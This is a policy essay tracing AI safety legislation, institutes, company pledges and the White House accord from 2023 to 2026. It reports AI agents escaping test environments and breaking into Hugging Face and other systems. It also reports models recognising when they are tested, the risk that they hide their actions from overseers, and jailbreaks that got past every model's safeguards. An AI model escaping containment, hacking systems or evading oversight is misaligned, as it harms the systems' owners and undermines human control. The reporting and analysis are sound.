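Several members responded to the warnings about control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said he was writing an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to share human values and obey human laws. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems doing their own research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a government could lose control of a superintelligence, but her time had run out and she got no answer. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

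Johnson also worried about China. He said that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and he asked whether safety would slow development. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for others. This is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and Torres holds it although his party is usually seen as the one concerned about safety.

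Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about conflicts of interest, since members of his team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that Anthropic's simple goal was to win the race and make technology that people could rely on. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that Clark had said many helpful things but kept pulling back from the worst of what Anthropic knew. Mowshowitz is partisan, but his criticism was good, because Clark told members that safety and speed were not in conflict for the moment, and a member who heard only that answer would have had no reason to think about slowing down.

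The committee took the forecasts more seriously than the Senate had in 2023, and some members drew both conclusions from them. That week the Senate was still considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it soon dropped.

### Jacob Coxon's post

Lieu was convinced by the summer of 2026, and in July he and Moran introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for powerful AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described it as a response to the risk of "catastrophic harm". Few other members treated that risk as urgent. Democrats were already arguing among themselves over whether to make modest deals with Republicans or hold out for sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

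On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to speak out.

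People who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger replied that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he himself put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

These warnings implied a timeline, since AI could hardly kill everyone by 2030 unless something far more capable than today's systems arrived before then. Hubinger's decade ran to 2036, while Coxon's ended in about four years. Coxon gave no probability.

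The post's timing also made it more alarming. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. Four days after the post, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Nobody can say how much of what followed was due to Coxon alone.

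Dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went on television to promote legislation on "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. His House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, said in a television interview that lawmakers had to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

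None of the members Solender quoted said when they expected AGI. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The others expressed alarm without repeating or disputing the forecast date.

Members of both camps supported creating a new committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu had privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. The anonymous sceptic liked the idea because it would spare the member's own staff having to learn about AI. Some other members privately objected that it would intrude on their committees' jurisdiction.

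### The bills, and why none of them moved

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The main safety proposals in mid-September came from six individuals or pairs.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Where it stood in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican), House | Require a kill switch in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced in July |
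| Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Introduced |
| John Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Require a kill switch that companies, not government, would control | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 |
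| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced but not introduced |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Build on an earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability | No published text |

Two of these sponsors had been sceptics in 2024. Lieu now wanted a government department to be able to switch a model off, and Obernolte was sponsoring a bill about catastrophic risk. His bill still stopped well short of the licensing he had rejected, and some safety advocates and Democrats opposed it because of its three-year ban on state laws.

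The Republicans who ran both chambers did very little. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and proposed calling AI executives to the White House. Thune, the Senate majority leader, was unsure his own bill would get any traction. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

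The leaders had the calendar as an excuse, since the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November 3 midterm elections. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms, and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

Supporters of regulation could not agree on a bill, and a shortage of time doesn't explain why. Members who thought the danger was urgent disagreed about how to reduce it. Sanders wanted a ban, while others wanted companies to report their risks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the Commerce Committee negotiations, but Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the negotiations would let the industry police itself.

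On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, thought Democrats were panicking when they could have used existing laws. They suspected AI companies wanted to slow down because they were burning through money. Many Democrats seemed content to campaign on the issue and legislate in 2027. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said, "This is so straightforward," and compared it with the much harder job of fixing the national debt.

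In November it emerged that one of Jeffries' staff had built an AI program to follow Democratic members' posts and draft lines for him. In a September memo about Coxon's resignation, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill and advised Jeffries not to echo Coxon's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats, according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa 2026). The memo is poor evidence of Jeffries' thinking, because his office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, and he had called publicly for urgent action.

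By September 28, the only measure Congress looked likely to pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Kokotajlo's testimony

On September 30, the day after the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley now chaired it. Law professor Paul Ohm and Chris Painter of METR also testified.

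Kokotajlo gave even odds on automated AI research by the end of 2028, and spent much of his testimony on why people might not notice if such a system went wrong. AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have been able to read many models' written reasoning, but he expected that to become less useful. Models are also getting better at hacking and could use it to hide what they had done. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more.

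Kokotajlo applied the same argument to the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had involved about a thousand AI agents. The models responsible had received some safety training and scored reasonably well on safety tests. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, for six days on site. His first recommendation was therefore much more transparency. He also asked the government to intervene, because the companies had agreed to slow down but had not yet done so.

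Hawley seems to have been more interested in legal liability. A viewer who commented on Kokotajlo's post about the hearing said Hawley wanted clear rules making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, though one comment is thin evidence. Kokotajlo replied that this was necessary but not enough, because companies would still have a huge incentive to reach AGI first and penalties might come long after the damage. The disagreement is important because courts have time to punish companies and change how they behave if AGI is decades away, but if it arrives in 2028, the first lawsuit might not be finished by then.

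### What had happened by December

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on January 3, 2027. None of the bills in the table had become law by December 4. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted to pass the kill switch bill in the lame-duck session. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described on December 4 what the party hoped to do the following year.

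AI had meanwhile become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter published on November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was "acting too slowly", and asked for a plan from the first day (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). Van Hollen replied by promising mandatory independent evaluations and a bipartisan joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). His plan combined safety investment with stronger export controls to hold back China.

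Hickenlooper's letter asked senators to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", the loop of AI improving AI that forecasters expect to cause a fast takeoff. This was a narrower target than that of Krishnamoorthi's bill, which was about AGI in general. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, likewise called for a joint committee because automated AI research was a "time-sensitive" threat. The people setting the Democrats' agenda had picked up some of the forecasters' specific claims as well as their alarm.

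The select committee was still only a proposal. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had asked for one in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper repeated the request in his letter. Creating a select committee is easier than passing a law, because each chamber can set one up without the president's agreement. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to have 56 seats at most. Democrats will also gain the power to subpoena witnesses, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, have been keeping a list of the investigations they promise. A new committee may well become the first lasting result of the September alarm in Congress, though it would not by itself restrain any AI company.

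### Counting the believers

It is much harder to establish how many members expect AGI soon than what they have said in hearings. In January 2026 one researcher tried to find out using language models, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. As *What Washington Says About AGI* describes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about human extinction, and how far competition with China drove the member's views.

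The published list names 21 members who took AGI seriously, or 4% of the 535 seats in Congress. Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from another 151 members, so the list is between 5% and 6% of those who had said something substantial about it.

Ten of the 21 are Republicans and eleven are Democrats, counting Sanders, an independent who sits with them. The researcher found no partisan split in how seriously members took AGI. By the researcher's descriptions, 14 showed at least some concern about safety, though some of those judgments were tentative. The other seven, six Republicans and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin, were worried mainly or only about losing to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

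The researcher also observed that three of the members most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, and Lieu studied computer science. This may be a sign that people who understand the technology fear it, but three is a small sample, and Obernolte, who has a degree in AI, did not fear a robot uprising in 2024.

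The count of 21 members who had spoken seriously about AGI by January is imprecise and probably too low. GPT-4o's scores were noisy, as the researcher acknowledged, and depended on the prompt. The researcher checked many of the quotes and found few errors, and spot-checked some of the scores, which seemed reasonable. But Tokuda made the list on very few statements, while some members who had said striking things at the China committee's hearing did not. Torres had talked about the first country to reach superintelligence, and Johnson had said that anyone who didn't feel urgency was not paying attention. Either the search missed those remarks or GPT-4o scored them too low to count.

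The biggest problem is that the method measures only what members say. A member who has said nothing may believe in short timelines and see no advantage in discussing them, and the 151 quiet members could include many such members or none. A member who has said a lot may be repeating a line that an aide wrote. Members can also take AGI seriously without expecting it soon, and the scoring did not cover when they expect it. Mace's fear of losing the AI race would make sense even if AGI were 20 years away.

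Members' statements do not predict their votes very well either. One commenter on the study, who had recently started working in politics, warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to object to. Events in September 2026 were consistent with this warning. Dozens of members, perhaps several times the number on the January list, demanded urgent action after Coxon's post, but Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. The increase in numbers probably reflects both new conviction and the approaching election.

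A private survey asking each member for the probability of AGI by a given date would measure belief much better. In a similar poll of the public in July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that most Americans expected AGI within five years, according to the TIME article. Voters may therefore have been more willing than most members of Congress to name a date at the time.

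## The view that urgency produces safety work

Many people who work on AI safety think that forecasts of near-term AGI have done good. They argue that governments rarely prepare for distant risks, so officials will fund testing laboratories and write safety rules only if they think advanced AI is coming soon.

Dario Amodei makes this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". People who judged AI in 2023 by what it could do that year saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and few of them saw any need to act. Safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would let governments see what was coming and react quickly, such as laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests.

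Testing advanced models takes trained staff, secure computers and the trust of the companies, all of which take time to acquire. Britain first set money aside for an AI taskforce in April 2023. Fourteen months later, Anthropic announced that the institute which grew out of the taskforce had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A government that waited for Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, and then moved at the same speed, would run its first such test in the summer of 2027, some months after the date by which the AI Futures Project now gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher. A latecomer could go faster by using the testing software Britain has given away since May 2024, but that software is available only because Britain started early.

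Amodei's account also poses a problem for his own side, because he says that forecasts mostly failed to persuade policymakers, who became more willing to act once Mythos made the dangers of AI "undeniable". A more careful version of the argument is that forecasts persuade a few officials to build something small, which can grow when the evidence arrives. This version can be tested against what governments have built since 2023, the reasons they gave for building it, and how much of it has lasted.

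### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

On April 24, 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Ministers wanted it to build national capability and keep the country competitive, and safety was not the main aim. They modelled it on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. A month earlier they had promised about £900 million for computing.

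The taskforce's purpose changed within eight weeks. On May 24 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". On May 30 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On June 18 the government put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had published an essay in the Financial Times that April headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth turned the taskforce towards safety research and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

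This is probably the best single piece of evidence that alarm about advanced AI produced safety work. The funding already existed, and officials changed its purpose after hearing the warnings. The release of a new model doesn't easily explain the change, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, before the government announced the taskforce.

It is less clear that a near date mattered, because Sunak could have held the views he expressed without expecting AGI by any particular year. In a speech on October 26, 2023, announcing that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, he warned that in extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely". But he also called this unlikely, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He said he was acting because the consequences would be very serious if it did happen. He also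 thought that companies shouldn't be left "marking their own homework".

A week later, Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a scientific report on the risks, which Yoshua Bengio later led. Several leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. None of this had legal force, and POLITICO reported in April 2024 that most of those companies were still not giving the institute access before release.

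Access improved that summer. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. It tested models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and found that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of every model in its first published round of tests. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025, so the institute still depended on the companies' cooperation.

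In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said that its work would not change, but that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Critics saw a retreat from safety, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI got more support after the renaming. The government's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, and in July the institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is about making AI systems do what their developers intend.

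### Biden's order and the American institute

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. The companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests.

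In the order, Biden gave "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" as a reason to act. At the signing he predicted more technological change in the next five or ten years than in the previous fifty. Both statements express urgency, but neither is a forecast of AGI. The order also covered much more than catastrophic risk, including fraud, discrimination and workers' rights. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had added to his worries.

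AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, lists the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government. The order's reporting rule was the part that put a new duty on AI developers. The Commerce Department began collecting safety-test results in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for regular reports that September, but never finished it.

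The department also set up a US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced while she was in Britain for the summit. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for 2024, about a twelfth of what Britain had first put into its taskforce, and it had a much smaller staff than the British body. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for such testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, with the companies' consent.

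Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was signed. On January 23, he signed another order directing officials to end the measures Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the centre would no longer hold innovators back. But he kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and told it to assess Chinese and other foreign models as well. In July, *Winning the Race* (2025), the Trump administration's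 AI action plan, gave the centre a leading part in testing frontier models for national security risks. Two months later OpenAI credited the centre's staff with finding security flaws that an attacker could have used to take control of its ChatGPT Agent product.

Supporters of the urgency argument can therefore point to a small team that kept its most useful function under a president who had promised to dismantle his predecessor's AI policy. The binding part of Biden's policy fared much worse. The centre also remains easy to abolish because no law establishes it. A 2024 Senate bill would have done so, but Congress never passed it. In February 2026, senators introduced a bill with the same name, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

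### California's two bills

California came closest to turning this argument into binding law before the danger arrived. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

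Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give people a false sense of security. He warned against fixed rules for a technology "still in its infancy" and asked a group of experts to advise him.

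Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law does not require a shutdown capability or audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the heaviest duties begin. Newsom said the law protected communities while letting the industry thrive. Its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026.

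Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had been the lead writer of Trump's AI action plan, opposed the first bill and supported the second. He told Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in September 2025 that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons were "a real threat model, obviously". He still thought that governments, especially democratic ones, were meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them. His main worry was that early rules are hard to undo. A legislature that wrote them before it understood the technology might focus on rogue AI when the bigger problem was the power of a few companies, or it might put an agency in charge that an industry could capture. He also thought that people may act on private guesses about the future, but should be much surer before imposing them on millions of others.

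Ball changed his mind about California because the abilities of a new kind of model, the reasoning model, impressed him. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1-preview, less than three weeks before Newsom's veto. SB 53, Wiener's second bill, also required less than the one Newsom vetoed. Ball regards transparency rules and whistleblower protections as useful in almost any future, and he would rather regulate companies than models. SB 53 moved some way in that direction by adding a revenue threshold to the computing threshold.

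Ball's account supports only part of the urgency argument. He accepted that superintelligence was probably coming, but he wanted early regulation because he had seen what the models could do, not because of that belief. Those who hold the urgency view can reply that he had a bill to support because Wiener and his allies had started early. Almost two years passed between the introduction of the first bill in February 2024 and the second taking effect in January 2026. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 80-fold in the next period of that length.

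Amodei had reached a similar position to Ball's by different reasoning. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In 2026 he decided that transparency laws were no longer enough. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, and he wants the government to be able to block their release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe aircraft.

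### The companies offer to slow down

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had become more cautious as well. When reports emerged in May that the White House was considering tests of powerful models before release, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called Mythos "a wakeup call" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). In June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The order also provided for classified benchmarks, which are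 hard for outsiders to check. By September a coalition of groups was asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that Congress needed it to write good laws (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The companies went further than the government in September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

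This is a short timeline for one particular danger, and here a near date was clearly part of the argument for safety work. Amodei thinks the date matters because developers could use extra time to learn how to control dangerous models. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal for a pause, because researchers could not have learned much about this from the weak models available then. Slowing down at that point, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models are now good material for research, and he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

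His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

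Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic. The leaders of four rival developers had never before taken this position together. But *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that other forces were still pushing the industry to go faster.

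Competition law is an obstacle to the second step, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down, and based their complaint on such public statements.

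Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that Trump administration officials called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The article described the exemption the companies wanted as broad. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that a company winning the race should not set its pace.

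So far the companies have acted only on the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. There is little sign yet that anyone has slowed down. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the companies had not, and METR estimated that Anthropic was moving faster in October than before.

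### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems they should not touch.
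2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people.

Trump called the accord "a form of protection" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). He also presented it as proof that the industry could police itself. He didn't mention AGI arriving soon, and two weeks earlier he had dismissed that sort of alarm as a hoax. The more obvious cause was a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached systems outside their tests. The accord's clause about models that hack was a direct response to these incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies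 hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a plan for their technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

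A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has checked any of its models. The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of auditors a giant loophole and asked who would audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

### Voluntary, small and reversible

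The main objection to the urgency view is that these measures are a weak result for three years of alarm. Most of them are voluntary, and a president can undo an executive order in a day. The accord resembles the promises that seven AI companies made to Biden in July 2023, which also included outside testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the new terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump called the new promises "morally binding", but no court will enforce them.

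The accord is hard to count as purely safety work, because Trump also used its launch to repeat his support for a rapid expansion of data centres. The launch came five weeks before midterm elections in which local opposition to data centres threatened Republicans, and he promised that the companies standing behind him would make "massive contributions" to the communities affected. The accord itself is about safety controls, and Trump would surely have backed the data centres without it, but a safety pledge may have made the expansion easier to defend.

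Supporters have two reasonable answers. First, voluntary arrangements can produce real information. The British institute could not compel anyone, but it still tested models before release and found ways round their safeguards. METR's study of Anthropic is another example, though the company kept much of the evidence secret. Second, a voluntary promise can become the basis for a law. The accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law, and Amodei called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks took the accord as evidence that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

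The second answer is weaker so far. California turned a looser set of company safety policies into legal duties, but the federal government has not done so in the three years since companies made their pledges to Biden. Some in Congress, such as Jay Obernolte, want to override the states. The first answer fits the cautious version of the urgency argument, in which early alarm leads governments to fund a small capacity to test models. Britain is the clearest case. The American institute is a more doubtful one, since its $10 million was useful but it still depends on the goodwill of each new administration.

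| Measure | Date | Public money | Binding on companies? | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | April 2023; renamed February 2025 | £100 million at first; £240 million in the 2025 spending review | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 1, 2023 | None | No | Yes, but nobody enforces it |
| Biden's executive order | October 30, 2023 | No dedicated fund | Yes, the reporting rule | No, revoked January 20, 2025 |
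| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023; renamed June 2025 | Up to $10 million for 2024 | No | Yes, with a changed remit |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | None | It would have been | Never took effect |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | None for enforcement in the act itself | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
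| Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity | June 2026 | No figure announced | No, it encourages early access | Yes |
| Company pledges to slow down | September 2026 | None | No | Anthropic has begun work with embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29, 2026 | None announced | No | Yes, with deadlines on December 31 and January 31 |

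## The view that urgency drives a race with China

Many people who follow AI policy think forecasts of near-term AGI have pushed the United States into a faster race with China, but they disagree about whether this is good. Some think AGI could give lasting dominance to whichever country builds it first, so a democracy should get there first and slow its rival down. Others think the story of a race to dominance is mostly false, but governments could make it true by acting on it.

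### The case for getting there first

A forecast that AGI is near leads someone to support a race only if they also believe that the first country to build it will keep its lead, that the rival is trying to build it or soon will, that the rival would use its dominance badly, and that hurrying does more good than harm.

People who accept all this have a serious argument that if China will build AGI whatever the United States does, American restraint changes only who gets it first. A one-party state with AGI might never lose power, because AI systems could do the work of police officers, censors and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but says it is reasonable to fear lasting totalitarian rule, a concern Leopold Aschenbrenner raised in *Situational Awareness*.

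Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AGI safer. A country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to pause and work on alignment during the period when AI was improving itself, while a country only a month ahead could not risk the delay. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

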